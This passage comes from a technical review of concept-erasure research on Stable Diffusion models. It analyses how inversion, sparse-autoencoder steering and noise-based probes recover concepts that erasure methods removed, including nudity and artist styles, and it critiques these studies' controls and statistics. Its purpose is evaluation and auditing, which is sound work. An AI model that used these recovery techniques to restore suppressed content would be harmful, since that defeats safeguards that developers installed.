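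Testing one concept with one erasure method is enough to show that the effect does not depend on the U-Net. It leaves open how well TINA+ would work on flow-matching models such as Flux, on which Rusanovsky and colleagues tested a different inversion method using the concept of parachutes.

### Seeds found with and without the erased weights

TINA always inverts a picture with the erased model's weights. *M-ErasureBench* compares seeds found this way with seeds from the unedited Stable Diffusion v1.4. The comparison is useful because a seed from the original model cannot compensate for anything that erasure changed.

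The benchmark covers ESD, UCE and Receler, which includes adversarial prompts in its training. The concepts are the ten CIFAR-10 classes, such as airplanes, cats and ships, with 150 generated pictures for each. The reproduction rate is the share of pictures in which an object detector finds the concept. When the prompt names the concept and the seed is random, the original model has a rate of 96.1%, which serves as a rough ceiling. Erasure lowers it to 26.5% for ESD, 18.5% for UCE and 15.0% for Receler.

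The next table gives the rates for recovered seeds under four prompts. The first number in each cell is for seeds found with the erased model's weights, and the second is for seeds found with the original model's. All the seeds come from plain DDIM inversion.

| Prompt | ESD | UCE | Receler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Null text | 92.9% / 57.3% | 94.9% / 95.2% | 94.4% / 79.0% |
| "image" | 70.7% / 40.7% | 74.7% / 58.9% | 77.3% / 44.8% |
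| "object" | 55.7% / 53.1% | 47.9% / 36.9% | 56.9% / 54.4% |
| The concept's name | 57.5% / 39.5% | 91.2% / 34.7% | 59.7% / 28.0% |

Under the null text, seeds found with the erased weights bring all three models close to the ceiling, so those rates don't distinguish the methods. The rates differ more with the original model's seeds. UCE stays at 95.2%, which fits a method that replaces only the matrices through which text enters. Its null-text behaviour has hardly changed, so the original seeds still produce the original images. ESD falls to 57.3%, so its null-text predictions must have changed enough that many of the original seeds no longer produce those images. This change doesn't show up when inversion uses the erased weights, because it finds new seeds.

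For an auditor, the original model's seeds are therefore the more informative test, although they too carry traces of the pictures they came from.

In a further experiment, Stable Diffusion v1.5 supplied the seeds instead of v1.4. The null-text rate rose to 89.9% for ESD and 90.5% for Receler, but fell from 95.2% to 78.1% for UCE. According to *M-ErasureBench*, seeds from a different model fall outside the region in which the erased model learned to suppress the concept. That would explain the increases for ESD and Receler but not the decrease for UCE. The exact rates for seeds from a different model warrant some caution until this difference is explained.

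*M-ErasureBench* also proposes a remedy, IRECE. Partway through generation, IRECE uses cross-attention maps to find the erased concept's region of the latent and overwrites it with fresh noise. For null-text seeds found with the erased weights, this cut the reproduction rate to 35.1% for ESD, 54.4% for UCE and 42.2% for Receler. However, anyone who runs the model on their own computer can leave IRECE out.

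### Why captions worked in one study and failed in another

Xiang and colleagues argue that text-guided DDIM inversion fails on erased models because the erasure "actively counteracts" the prompt. Their evidence includes the method's 30% success rate for tench on an ESD model. But Rusanovsky and colleagues also used captions with an ESD model, and the classifier found a tench in 78% of their reconstructions, the same share as for the original model. Both teams took their target pictures and classifiers from the protocol of Zhang and colleagues.

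The clearest difference is the inversion method, since the 30% comes from standard DDIM inversion, whereas Rusanovsky and colleagues used the more accurate ReNoise. An accurate inversion can compensate for even a large distortion of the noise prediction, as the example with a faulty noise estimate showed, but an approximate one cannot.

The wording of the prompts probably matters less. Xiang and colleagues describe the text condition as the target concept, such as "Van Gogh style", whereas Rusanovsky and colleagues used each picture's full caption. A caption also describes the rest of the scene, which may keep the predictions closer to the picture, but it still contains the erased name and so does not avoid the altered response.

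Guidance could widen the gap between the two studies. All regeneration in the TINA experiments uses a guidance strength of 7.5, and with a real prompt the conditional and unconditional predictions no longer cancel, so guidance multiplies ESD's push away from the concept by 7.5. Inversion can compensate if it is accurate and uses the same strength as the regeneration. If it uses a lower strength, as in the standard recipe described by Mokady and colleagues, the sampler leaves the recorded path whether or not the concept was erased. How much guidance widens the gap therefore depends on whether each study used the same strength for inversion and regeneration.

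The rates in *M-ErasureBench* support this reading. None of the three methods erased the word "object", yet the reproduction rate falls to between 48% and 57% with that prompt. For ESD, the rate is about the same with the concept's own name. Any prompt can apparently disturb plain DDIM inversion with guidance, so a failed reconstruction does not prove that the erasure prevented it. UCE keeps a rate of 91.2% with the erased name, perhaps because the edit made the name act almost like an empty prompt and left guidance little to amplify. Text-guided inversion of the same tench pictures on the original model would have shown how much of the failure was due to ESD.

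Results for plain DDIM inversion under the null text also conflict. Xiang and colleagues found it inadequate, while in *M-ErasureBench* it reached 93% to 95%. The tests used different criteria for success. Xiang and colleagues describe copies with the right layout but blurred textures. A detector can still find a ship or a cat in such a copy, but a classifier that has to tell a tench from other fish, or Van Gogh from 128 other styles, needs the detail. *M-ErasureBench* also used DDIM in both directions, so its seeds did not have to work with a different sampler.

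### Do the internal activations reveal the concept?

Xiang and colleagues also examined activations inside the erased models, which are the numbers passed between layers. For each of four concepts (tench, churches, parachutes and garbage trucks), they fed 50 TINA seeds to the corresponding ESD model under the null text and recorded the activations in the middle of the U-Net. They then plotted the seeds and activations with t-SNE, which arranges high-dimensional data on a plane so that similar items end up close together. The seeds of the four concepts were mixed together, while the activations formed four separate clusters. In the conference paper, they concluded that this "confirms" that the knowledge persists. The TINA+ paper repeats the analysis and calls the result only "consistent with" that idea.

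The weaker wording is right because almost any network that processes images will respond differently to a fish held in front of green water and a stone tower against the sky, even if it has no representation of the concept "tench". The two pictures differ in colour, outline and texture. If the seeds lead the model to redraw the target pictures, the activations should cluster whether the model has retained the concept or the seeds supply the information.

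The design also has a more basic problem. Each concept's seeds went through a different model, so any difference between the four models' weights could separate the four groups of activations, even if all four models received the same input. This is especially troubling if the activations come from a single pass over the seeds, because the seeds themselves look alike across concepts.

The mixing of seeds from different concepts in the t-SNE plot does not show that the seeds are ordinary noise, either. The plot compares the seeds with each other, not with fresh random draws. They could all share the same leftover pattern, or differ by concept in ways that t-SNE does not show.

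A better control would run all 200 seeds through the same erased model, to rule out effects of different weights. Another would add pictures of things the model had never learned to draw. If those formed a neat cluster of their own, clustering could not show whether erasure had removed the tench.

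## Whether a model that never learned the concept would pass the same test

The tester supplies the picture and a seed can store all of it, so the model may do little more than decode the seed. Seeds and clean latents map one-to-one if the network is smooth enough, so even a model that had never learned to draw a church would have a seed for every picture of one.

An extreme case shows how little the model has to do. Suppose the U-Net is broken and always outputs zero. The exact backward step then loses its second term:

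z_t = C1 z_(t−1)

Each step only shrinks the latent, so the seed is √ᾱ_T z_0. In Stable Diffusion v1.4, √ᾱ_T is about 0.07, so the seed is the picture's latent scaled down to about 7%. Sampling divides by the same factor, so the broken model returns the picture exactly. The regenerated picture alone therefore can't show whether a model can draw churches.

### A network with random weights

Xiang and colleagues ran a similar experiment as a control for TINA+. They gave the U-Net random weights, inverted 50 pictures in Van Gogh's style and 50 pictures of a real person under the null text, and regenerated them. The network had learned nothing about the style or the person, so every regenerated picture in which the classifier detects one of them is a false positive.

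| Inversion method | Van Gogh | Real person |
|---|---|---|
| Plain DDIM inversion | 48% | 86% |
| TINA | 60% | 88% |
| TINA with a partly noised start | 28% | 60% |
| TINA+ | 0% | 0% |

TINA, the method from their earlier conference paper, gave more false positives than plain DDIM inversion. Its copies were also closer to the targets. The average distance for Van Gogh fell from 0.212 to 0.181 on DreamSim, a measure of visual distance trained to agree with human judgements. This is what we would expect if the objection is right, since a more accurate inversion stores the picture in the seed more accurately.

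Given this control, the conference paper's results on Van Gogh's style are weak evidence by themselves that the erased models had kept that style. Xiang and colleagues reported success rates of 44% to 80% against eight erasure methods, with an average of 69.5%. The untrained network, with random weights, reached 60%. That is about ten points below the average, and chance alone can produce a gap of that size with 50 pictures per rate. The rate for STEREO, 44%, is lower than the untrained network's.

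The same doubt applies to the rates of 93% to 95% in *M-ErasureBench* because they also came from plain DDIM inversion under the null text. Rusanovsky and colleagues did not test ReNoise on an untrained network, but it would probably succeed there too because it solves the same backward equation.

### Checking the latent's energy

The untrained network can be recognized by its short latents. A trained network predicts noise whose entries have a variance of about 1, and during inversion this noise lengthens the latent until it is about as long as a random seed. The untrained network's predictions are too small, so the latent shrinks.

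TINA+ uses this difference. Xiang and colleagues call the squared length ‖z_t‖² the latent energy, and they calculate its expected value from the training formula z_t = √ᾱ_t z_0 + √(1−ᾱ_t) ε. When one squares this and averages over the noise, the cross term between picture and noise vanishes, which leaves

m_t = ᾱ_t ‖z_0‖² + (1−ᾱ_t) k

where k is 16,384, the number of entries. The variance of the energy is

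v_t = 2(1−ᾱ_t)² k + 4ᾱ_t (1−ᾱ_t) ‖z_0‖²

The first term comes from random variation in the length of the noise, and the second from chance alignment between the noise and the picture. The score

r_t = (‖z_t‖² − m_t) / √v_t

gives the deviation from the expected energy in standard deviations.

If a picture's clean latent has an energy of 12,000, the expected energy halfway along the schedule, at ᾱ_t = 0.5, is 6,000 + 8,192 = 14,192, with a standard deviation of 142. The broken network halves the energy to 6,000, so its score is −58. Xiang and colleagues saw the same pattern in the random network, where the energy fell when it should have risen. In the original Stable Diffusion v1.4, the energy followed the expected curve reasonably well.

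TINA+ adds a penalty to the mismatch that TINA minimises at each step:

max(0, −r_t − τ)²

τ is a tolerance, so the penalty is zero unless the energy is far too low. It does not apply to energy that is too high, because the false reconstructions came from latents that were too short. On the original model, the penalty appears to have stayed at zero in the part of the path that Xiang and colleagues plotted. In the broken network, it would prevent the copy, because the only exact solution of each backward step is a shorter latent, and a latent long enough to avoid the penalty no longer reproduces the picture.

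The other change is that TINA+ starts the inversion from a partly noised latent, because the score is unreliable in the first steps from a clean one. At ᾱ_t = 0.999, the standard deviation in the example is only 7, so a 0.1% error in the energy moves the score by almost two. The new starting point alone cut the false positives for Van Gogh from 60% to 28%, and the penalty removed the rest.

Xiang and colleagues considered the simpler option of running the inversion without a penalty and rejecting the result if the energy is too low. They preferred to build the check into the search, so that an invalid run ends in a visibly failed picture. An auditor would lose little by rejecting afterwards, because the seed NLL measures the same length. For the broken network it would be about 15,084, which is 90 standard deviations below the average for random seeds. But the relative distance d_N might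 not reveal this, because the seeds of unrelated pictures would be just as short and the ratio would stay near 1.

### The cost on erased models

A check would be of little use if it rejected most erased models along with the untrained network. The table compares the two versions of the method on Van Gogh's style.

| Model | TINA | TINA+ |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 60% | 0% |
| STEREO | 44% | 46% |
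| ESD | 70% | 60% |
| AdvUnlearn | 70% | 68% |
| FMN | 72% | 70% |
| MACE | 72% | 72% |
| AC | 74% | 72% |
| RECE | 74% | 72% |
| SPM | 80% | 74% |

The average over the erased models falls from 69.5% to 66.8%. For tench, the five methods that appear in both papers average 72% with either version. For nudity, the average rises from 83.4% to 91.7%, although the two papers used different numbers of pictures. The penalty therefore seems to lower the averages only slightly, if at all, but the figures come from two papers, and Xiang and colleagues did not run TINA+ on erased models without the penalty.

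The random network produced no false positives in 50 pictures, but that is compatible with a true rate of up to about 6%, and the test included no objects such as churches or tench. Still, the gap between 0% and 66.8% is far too large to be chance, so the erased models evidently do something in these reconstructions that the untrained network cannot.

### A model that passes without having learned any picture

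That something could be very general. Imagine a model that has learned a single number from its training data, the variance s² of the entries in a clean latent. Its best noise estimate is the formula from the one-dimensional example, applied to each entry separately:

ε(z_t, t) = √(1−ᾱ_t) z_t / (s² ᾱ_t + 1 − ᾱ_t)

Under the probability-flow ODE, each latent grows in proportion to the standard deviation at its noise level:

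z_t = z_0 √((s² ᾱ_t + 1 − ᾱ_t) / s²)

For a picture of average energy, ‖z_0‖² = s²k, and the energy along the path is

‖z_t‖² = k (s² ᾱ_t + 1 − ᾱ_t) = ᾱ_t ‖z_0‖² + (1−ᾱ_t) k

This equals m_t, so the score is zero at every noise level. The seed is z_0/s, a rescaled copy of the picture's latent, and its NLL is 23,248, the average for random seeds. Sampling from this seed returns the picture. With a finite number of DDIM steps, the exact inverse makes the seed slightly longer, but the one-sided penalty does not penalize the extra length.

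A model that just rescales the noise can produce only meaningless texture from a random seed. It would still pass the energy check, the likelihood check and the comparison of pictures, for a church or any other image of average energy. The energy check rules out networks whose predicted noise has the wrong size, but it cannot rule out a competent model trained on everything except churches.

Xiang and colleagues claim in the TINA+ abstract to have "stronger evidence" that visual knowledge persists. That is fair relative to the conference paper, but concluding that the erased models kept the specific concept requires a different control.

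### A shuffled church

Rusanovsky and colleagues worry that inversion might be "too powerful for this task". In response, they point to the shuffled church picture, whose seed was less likely than the intact picture's and gave a poorer copy.

Shuffling moved the seed's NLL from about two standard deviations below the average for random seeds to about seven above. The regenerated copy of the shuffled picture had a typical error of 18% of the brightness range, compared with 5% for the intact church. Rusanovsky and colleagues then put the copy's 8×8-pixel patches back in order. The classifier's score for "church" fell from 0.99 to about 0.0001, but the similarity measured by CLIP, a model that scores how well a picture matches a text, fell by only 10%.

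Rusanovsky and colleagues worry about the partial success because a model that can invert such unusual pictures may also retain traces of erased concepts. But the test also shows that the procedure reproduces some arrays of pixels better than others.

However, shuffling destroys features that photographs share, such as continuous edges and smooth surfaces. A model trained without churches would still have learned those features from other buildings. The image encoder and decoder may also account for part of the error, because their training did not prepare them for shuffled images. Rusanovsky and colleagues do not report how well the encoder and decoder alone reproduce these images. A more relevant comparison would use an intact picture of something the model had never learned.

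The shuffled church also shows a limit of TINA+'s penalty, which acts only on low energy. Its seed's NLL of 23,890 corresponds to an energy of 17,668, well above the expected 16,384, so the penalty would not apply to it.

### Churches from a model trained on dogs

Researchers outside concept erasure have inverted pictures of things a model never learned. Zhu, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Discovery and Expansion of New Domains within Diffusion Models*, used a diffusion model trained only on dog faces. The model works directly on pixels and takes no prompt, so neither a separate decoder nor a caption could help it reproduce a picture. They inverted 1,000 test pictures from other domains with DDIM and then regenerated them.

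A model that had never learned churches reproduced them practically as well as dogs, with a mean absolute error of 0.074 for churches and 0.073 for dogs. The error was 0.073 for human faces, 0.072 for bedrooms, 0.067 for galaxies and 0.077 for simulated astrophysical radiation. For comparison, four methods for inverting generators trained on human faces had errors of 0.062 to 0.092 on human faces.

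The same model cannot draw a church by ordinary sampling. According to Zhu and colleagues, seeds drawn at random from the standard normal distribution produce pictures from the training domain, in this case dogs. Even seeds drawn from a normal distribution fitted to the recovered seeds were unreliable, because the output tended to revert to the model's original domain. Adding randomness to the sampling steps gradually turned a regenerated human face into something more like a dog.

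The lengths of the seeds would not have revealed the difference. Two random seeds with 196,608 entries each lie about 627 apart. The recovered dog seeds were 607.4 apart on average and the church seeds 609.9. If these distances describe the noisiest latents, the lengths of the church seeds are slightly more typical of random seeds than those of the dog seeds. With dogs as the reference set, churches would then have a d_N below 1. Rusanovsky and colleagues would read this as a sign of failed erasure, although here there was nothing to erase.

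A linear classifier, which uses a seed's individual entries as well as its overall length, did distinguish church seeds from dog seeds with 99% accuracy and human-face seeds from dog seeds with 97%. This could lead to a better test, but recovered seeds keep traces of their pictures, which the classifier may have picked up. It might separate church seeds from dog seeds just as easily in a model trained on both churches and dogs.

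Zhu and colleagues also generated new pictures of unfamiliar domains without changing any weights. They started from up to 1,000 recovered seeds, moved part of the way towards other seeds drawn from the fitted distribution, and discarded about 84% of the candidates based on their distances and angles. Generating new pictures is therefore a harder test than reproducing existing ones, but a tester with enough examples may be able to pass it even if the model never learned the concept.

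### The missing control

The decisive comparison needs three models: one trained on a full set of pictures, the same model after an erasure method has removed churches, and one trained on the same set without the churches. A tester would invert the same church pictures in all three and compare the detection rates, PSNR and seed NLLs. If the model trained without churches did clearly worse than the full one, the erased model's position between them would indicate how much of the concept it had kept. If all three did equally well, the test could not distinguish retained knowledge from a general ability to reproduce pictures.

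Neither Rusanovsky and colleagues nor Xiang and colleagues ran the test on a model that never learned the concept, and Zhu and colleagues did not test erased models. Training a full-scale model for this control would be expensive, and Rusanovsky and colleagues say that retraining large models is often infeasible. Stable Diffusion 2.0 was trained on filtered data, but it still produced some explicit images in the ESD paper's test, so it is an imperfect substitute. Small generators trained on a few kinds of picture would be affordable, though the results might not hold for larger models.

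Judging by the dog experiment, all three models would probably reproduce the pictures about equally well. A Stable Diffusion model trained without churches would have an easier task than the dog model, because it would have learned from castles, towers and brick walls. Seed NLL is harder to predict because it also depends on the inversion method and on how smooth the pictures are.

Rusanovsky and colleagues define memory so broadly that even the model never trained on churches would count as remembering them, provided the seeds are likely enough. But they also claim that information about the erased concept "persists", and a successful reconstruction supports that claim only if it depends on what the model learned about churches before the erasure.

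### Giving the model less to work with

Withholding part of the picture also weakens the objection. Lu and colleagues asked erased models to fill in a missing region of an image. STEREO and GA, an erasure method based on gradient ascent, produced little or no meaningful content. Yet TINA+ recovered tench from STEREO models in 66% of cases and churches in 78%. The tests differ in other ways too, but the contrast suggests that TINA+'s success against STEREO depends largely on having the complete picture. In a related test, the original model ran the first 5 or 10 of 50 sampling steps and the erased model finished the picture, so the erased model was again given part of the answer.

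Shi, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *What Remains After Concept Erasure?*, try to recover erased concepts without supplying a picture. They use sparse autoencoders, which describe a network's activations as combinations of a few features. They compare prompts that differ only in the concept, such as "cat" and "dog" in the same scene, to find a few dozen features whose response has weakened in the erased model. During generation, they add the original model's response for those features to the erased model's activations. This addition is the same for every test prompt and seed, so it cannot encode any particular picture. As a control, they apply the same values to randomly chosen features.

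The table gives the share of pictures in which a detector found the concept, with the selected features first and the random ones second.

| Concept | ESD-x | ESD-u | UCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 74% / 0% | 10% / 0% | 76% / 0% |
| Truck | 96% / 4% | 79% / 8% | 62% / 0% |
| Van Gogh | 12% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 15% / 0% |

These results are exploratory, and Shi and colleagues report the better result from two ways of choosing where to intervene. Some of the successes contain only a texture or part of the object. Even so, the comparison with random features rules out the possibility that any disturbance of this size would bring the object back. Van Gogh's style hardly returns, whereas TINA+ recovered it from an ESD model in 60% of cases. Part of that gap may arise because the seed can carry brushwork from the target picture, although Shi and colleagues warn that a failure shows only that the direction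 and strength they tested did not work.

The objection still partly applies to their probe, because the added values come from the original model and carry information about the concept. Shi and colleagues accept that the erased model may be building the object from those values.

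## How much probability the concept keeps after erasure

An erased model might reproduce every church picture that a tester inverts and still almost never generate a church from a random seed. A concept's probability mass is the chance that a random seed yields a picture of it, for a given model and prompt. Rusanovsky and colleagues require a forgotten concept to have a low likelihood, which is most naturally read as a low mass. But they measured the density of individual seeds, which can stay the same while the mass falls sharply.

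### Seed density, image density and mass

The density of a seed, N(z_T), is the height of the standard normal distribution at that seed. It is the same before and after erasure because the software draws seeds from this distribution in both cases. The density of an image, p(z_0), depends on the model and is high when much of the model's output falls in a small region around the clean latent z_0.

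Neither density is a probability. In Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024), in *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox*, the informal rule is "probability mass = density × volume", and this rule also connects the two densities. Take a tiny region of clean latents around z_0, with volume V. Inversion carries it to a region of seeds around z_T, with volume V × |det ∂z_T/∂z_0|. The determinant measures how much inversion stretches or squeezes volumes at that point. A random seed lands in this region with probability N(z_T) × |det ∂z_T/∂z_0| × V, and exactly then the model produces a latent in the original region. Dividing by V and taking logarithms gives the change-of-variables formula:

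log p(z_0) = log N(z_T) + log |det ∂z_T/∂z_0|

The seed NLL is the first term with its sign reversed, so it leaves out the second term entirely.

That term can be large. In the one-dimensional example with variance 0.25, inversion doubles every value, so the determinant is 2. The clean value 0 therefore has an image density of 0.798, twice its seed density of 0.399. A latent has 16,384 entries, and the stretching multiplies across them. If one model stretches every entry by just 1% more than another, their second terms differ by 16,384 × ln 1.01 = 163, almost twice the standard deviation of the NLL of random seeds.

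Leaving out the determinant can reverse a comparison between two models. For a picture with an energy of 12,000, the broken U-Net that always outputs zero gives a seed NLL of about 15,084, far below that of any random seed. But inversion shrank every entry to about 7% of its size, so the log-determinant term is roughly −44,000 and the image NLL is about 59,000. The model that only rescales noise gives the same picture a seed NLL of 23,248 and an image NLL of about 20,700. The broken model therefore makes the picture vastly less likely than the rescaling model does, even though its seed NLL is lower.

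### The same density with a hundredth of the mass

The next two examples use invented numbers. Suppose first that a seed and a clean picture are each a single number, and that pictures between 2 and 3 show a church. Seeds from 0.5 to 0.6 lead to a church before erasure, but only those from 0.5 to 0.501 do afterward.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Seeds that yield a church | 0.5 to 0.6 | 0.5 to 0.501 |
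| Density of the middle seed | 0.343 | 0.352 |
| Average density of a church image | 0.034 | 0.00035 |
| Mass of the concept | 3.4% | 0.035% |

After erasure, the model draws about a hundredth as many churches as before. A tester who inverts a church picture still finds a seed in the middle of the normal distribution, and the density at that seed is 3% higher than it was before erasure. The drop in probability shows up only in the determinant, which fell from 0.1 to 0.001.

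Conversely, erasure could make the churches' seeds look much less likely while the model draws as many churches as before. This would happen if erasure moved the churches to the seeds above 1.82, which together also have a mass of 3.4%, although the density at 1.82 is only 0.076.

Suppose that, with full-sized seeds, the original model draws a church whenever one particular entry is positive, which is true of half of all seeds. After erasure, it does so only when that entry exceeds 4.75, which happens in about one random seed in a million. At the edge of this region, the square of the entry is 22.6, compared with an average of 1, so the seed's NLL is (22.6 − 1)/2 = 10.8 higher than it would otherwise be, or 0.12 standard deviations. The recovered seeds of ordinary photographs in the original Stable Diffusion v1.4 were about five standard deviations from normal, so a shift of 0.12 would be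 too small to notice.

A likely seed therefore does not establish that the concept kept its probability. It also does not show that the concept lost probability, since a model unchanged by erasure would have equally likely seeds.

### Density in the search for unfamiliar pictures

Researchers found the same gap between density and mass when they tried to use generative models to detect unfamiliar inputs. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) describes a model trained on CIFAR-10 that gives a higher density to photographs of house numbers than to its own training pictures of animals and vehicles. Yet its samples never look like house numbers.

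One proposed test of whether an input belongs to the typical set is whether its log-density is close to the average. Comparing the NLLs of recovered seeds with those of random seeds is a test of this kind. *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (2020) explains that people like to run the test on latent variables instead of the data because the typical set is hard to generalise beyond simple distributions such as the normal distribution.

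Nalisnick and colleagues also note that their test can fail when the inputs come from a distribution whose typical set lies inside the model's. This is true of church seeds in the 16,384-dimensional example, because practically all of them have ordinary length whether they make up half of the seeds or a millionth.

Le Lan and Dinh (2020) raise a more basic objection in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*. An invertible change of coordinates leaves the probability of any set unchanged, but it lowers the density where it spreads points apart and raises it where it crowds them together. They show that a suitable change can reverse the ranking of points by density, or make the density the same everywhere. They also apply the argument to typicality tests.

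DDIM sampling is such a change of coordinates, at least when it is one-to-one. In seed coordinates, every model has the same distribution, the standard normal. Erasure can change which seeds lead to churches, but it cannot lower the density of the seed space itself. Inferring a loss of knowledge from seed densities therefore requires a reason to expect that erasure moves church seeds outwards or inwards instead of reducing their number.

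Image density can be high even where there is little probability mass. Kamkari and colleagues imagine a model whose output forms two clusters in three dimensions, the first spread out in two directions and the second in only one. If both clusters are ten million times narrower in their thin directions than in their wide ones, the density at the centre of the second is about ten times higher than at the centre of the first, even though the second receives only one sample in a million. They argue that simple pictures can get high densities because the model's output varies in few directions around them. A model that draws parachutes and brick churches equally often might therefore give a higher density to a parachute against a plain sky than to a brick church.

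### Counting churches from random seeds

The most direct way to estimate the mass is to draw random seeds, generate a picture from each and count the churches with a classifier. If it finds 40 in 1,000 pictures, the mass is about 4%. Finding none still gives an upper bound. With a mass of p, the chance of N misses in a row is (1 − p)^N, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/N. So if 1,000 draws yield no church, the mass is below 0.3% with 95% confidence.

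Small probabilities take many pictures to measure. Lowering the upper limit on the probability to one in a million takes 3 million pictures, or about 100 days on one processor at three seconds each. The classifier would also have to mistake other buildings for churches less often than once in a million pictures.

The standard prompt test already measures how much probability an erased model gives a concept under its own name. In the 2025 preprint by Lu and colleagues, the classifier recognised the concept in about 78% of the original model's pictures. For seven erasure methods, the rate under ordinary prompts was between 0% and 4.4%, so the probability had fallen by a factor of about 18 or more. For two of those methods, ESD and UCE, Rusanovsky and colleagues found the seeds about as likely as before. The two teams did not test the same concepts throughout, but the contrast fits the invented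 examples, since the seed test missed a large fall in probability that a simple count detects.

This count applies to one prompt. Under the null text, even the original model draws a church only occasionally, so comparing the models takes many more pictures. Suppose the original model draws a church once in 1,000 pictures and the erased model half as often. In 10,000 pictures from each, there would be about 10 churches from the original and 5 from the erased model, a difference that often arises by chance. In 50,000 pictures from each, the counts would be about 50 and 25, which is fairly clear evidence that the erased model draws churches less often.

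### Image likelihoods and perturbed seeds

A tester can also add the missing determinant to the seed NLL. The matrix ∂z_T/∂z_0 has 268 million entries, too many to compute its determinant directly, but under the probability-flow ODE the logarithm of the determinant equals the rate at which the flow stretches volume, summed along the path. The tester can estimate that rate with a few random test vectors. Kamkari and colleagues use likelihoods from diffusion models to detect unfamiliar pictures.

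Image densities become more useful when the tester compares the same pictures before and after erasure. If the church pictures are random draws from the original model, then for a fixed prompt

mass after / mass before = average of p_new(z_0) / p_orig(z_0)

where the average runs over those pictures. In the first invented example, the ratio is about 0.01 for every picture, which correctly gives the hundredfold loss. The differences in log-density between real models could easily vary by hundreds from one picture to the next, however. One picture in the sample would then dominate the average, and the estimate would be worthless. A tester could still report the typical change in log-density, which would show whether erasure had made these particular pictures rarer.

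The remaining approach is to start from a recovered seed and see how far one can move it before the church disappears. Simply adding noise would make the seed too long, so the tester mixes it with a fresh random seed n:

z' = √(1−s²) z + s n

The mixed seed is the recovered seed at s = 0 and an ordinary random draw at s = 1. If the recovered seed has normal length, the mixing weights keep the mixed seed at about that length for all s between 0 and 1.

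Small perturbations can be misleading in high dimensions. The model in the earlier example draws a church only when one entry of the seed exceeds 4.75. The table gives the chance that it still draws a church after the tester perturbs a recovered seed in which this entry is 5.

| s | Chance of a church |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 99% |
| 0.3 | 53% |
| 0.5 | 20% |
| 0.8 | 1.4% |
| 1 | 0.0001% |

At s = 0.1, the seed has moved by a tenth of its length and the church almost always survives, even though churches occupy only a millionth of seed space. This is because the noise is spread over 16,384 entries and barely changes the one that matters. A tester therefore needs the whole curve up to s = 1, and the same curve for the original model. Multilevel splitting, a statistical method for such rare events, estimates the probability in stages. With six stages that each keep a tenth of the seeds, it can estimate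 a probability of one in a million from thousands of pictures instead of millions. It requires a classifier score that rises gradually as the pictures become more like churches.

### Avoidance and destruction

Lu and colleagues describe two accounts of erasure, guidance-based avoidance and destruction-based removal. After avoidance, the prompt "church" no longer produces churches, but the model may still be able to generate them. After destruction, the guidance still works, so the prompt produces something similar that is still likely under the model. Avoidance lowers the concept's probability under its name, while destruction lowers it under the null text too.

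With a one-to-one sampler, even destroying a concept cannot reduce its probability to exactly zero, because every region of clean latents with nonzero volume corresponds to a region of seeds with nonzero volume, and the normal density is positive everywhere. The preprint includes a proof sketch that random noise during sampling gives an erased concept a positive probability, provided that the model retains some trace of it. The sketch does not show how much difference the noise makes, since a positive probability can be as small as 10^−300.

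Their noise-based probe tests this in practice. It keeps the concept's ordinary prompt but adds more random noise after each denoising step than usual samplers do. If erasure merely steers the model away from churches, the added noise may push it back towards them. The probe needs no picture of the concept, so it avoids the main objection to recovered seeds, which is that the seeds themselves supply the picture.

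For each prompt, Lu and colleagues generated 24 pictures with different amounts of noise and kept the one that CLIP scored as closest to the concept. The table gives the share of pictures in which the classifier detected the concept, averaged over concepts. The last column gives the same share for prompts about other things, which erasure should not have affected.

| Erasure method | Plain prompt | Noise, best of 24 | Textual inversion | Unrelated concepts |
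|---|---|---|---|---|
| STEREO | 0.0% | 1.1% | 6.3% | 52.8% |
| GA | 0.6% | 2.7% | 0.6% | 52.2% |
| Task vector | 2.2% | 11.0% | 6.2% | 60.4% |
| RECE | 4.0% | 13.0% | 58.2% | 71.7% |
| UCE | 4.4% | 21.9% | 71.2% | 75.0% |
| ESD-u | 1.0% | 27.7% | 31.8% | 70.4% |
| ESD-x | 3.6% | 30.7% | 65.9% | 71.3% |

The noise brings the concept back fairly often in ESD and UCE models and hardly ever in STEREO and GA models. It sometimes produces a church where both textual inversion and UnlearnDiffAtk fail. Lu and colleagues conclude that most existing methods make the model avoid the concept rather than destroy the model's knowledge of it.

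Each rate in the noise column is based on the best of 24 attempts, so it does not measure the concept's probability mass. If a model draws the concept in 1% of single attempts, at least one of 24 independent attempts succeeds with probability 1 − 0.99^24 = 21%. ESD-u starts from 1.0%, so 24 ordinary pictures per prompt might have brought it most of the way to 27.7% without extra noise. For UCE, the same calculation gives 66%, three times what the probe achieved. These calculated figures are too high, because real attempts are not independent (some concepts come back much more readily than others) and because CLIP may not select the picture that the classifier would have accepted. Even so, we would need a control that picks the best of 24 ordinary pictures before crediting the extra noise with the recovery.

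Another comparison in the preprint gives stronger evidence that noise matters. With DDPM, a standard sampler that adds a moderate amount of fresh noise at each step, the classifier found the concept in 13.0% of pictures from ESD-u, 20.4% from ESD-x and 16.9% from UCE. If each rate comes from one picture per prompt, switching from deterministic sampling to DDPM multiplied ESD-u's rate by 13.

In an ideal diffusion model, the choice of sampler would make no difference, because the probability-flow ODE and the random process give the same distribution of pictures. Erasure changes the noise predictions at each step, and the new predictions need not be consistent with a single diffusion model. This may be why the two samplers disagree, although guidance also disturbs the equivalence. The probability mass measured with DDIM sampling can therefore understate how often people who use a different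 sampler will see the concept.

The low rates for STEREO and GA may partly reflect broad damage to the models rather than the removal of one concept. Their models drew unrelated concepts recognisably in only about 53% and 52% of pictures. Each unrelated concept was one of the 13 in the study, so the original model's 78% is a reasonable baseline, and both models seem to have lost about a third of their general ability.

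Lu and colleagues also increased the strength of erasure gradually and observed what the model generated from the concept's name. Models erased with GA or the task-vector method tended to settle on one substitute, as one would expect if the prompt still leads towards the concept but generation stops at its nearest surviving neighbour. ESD models produced more varied pictures. Lu and colleagues concede that avoidance can also yield a consistent substitute.

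The final version of the study adds a probe in which a small classifier, trained on noisy latents, steers each step towards the concept. This probe recovered traces of the concept even from models that had resisted other probes. Because it searches for the concept, its success rate also does not estimate how much probability the concept keeps. The classifier also supplies information about what the concept looks like.

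None of these probes measures how often the concept appears without a prompt or steering. Counting how often it appears under the null text, before and after erasure, would more directly test the claim that erasure destroys the concept.

### A method that claims to destroy

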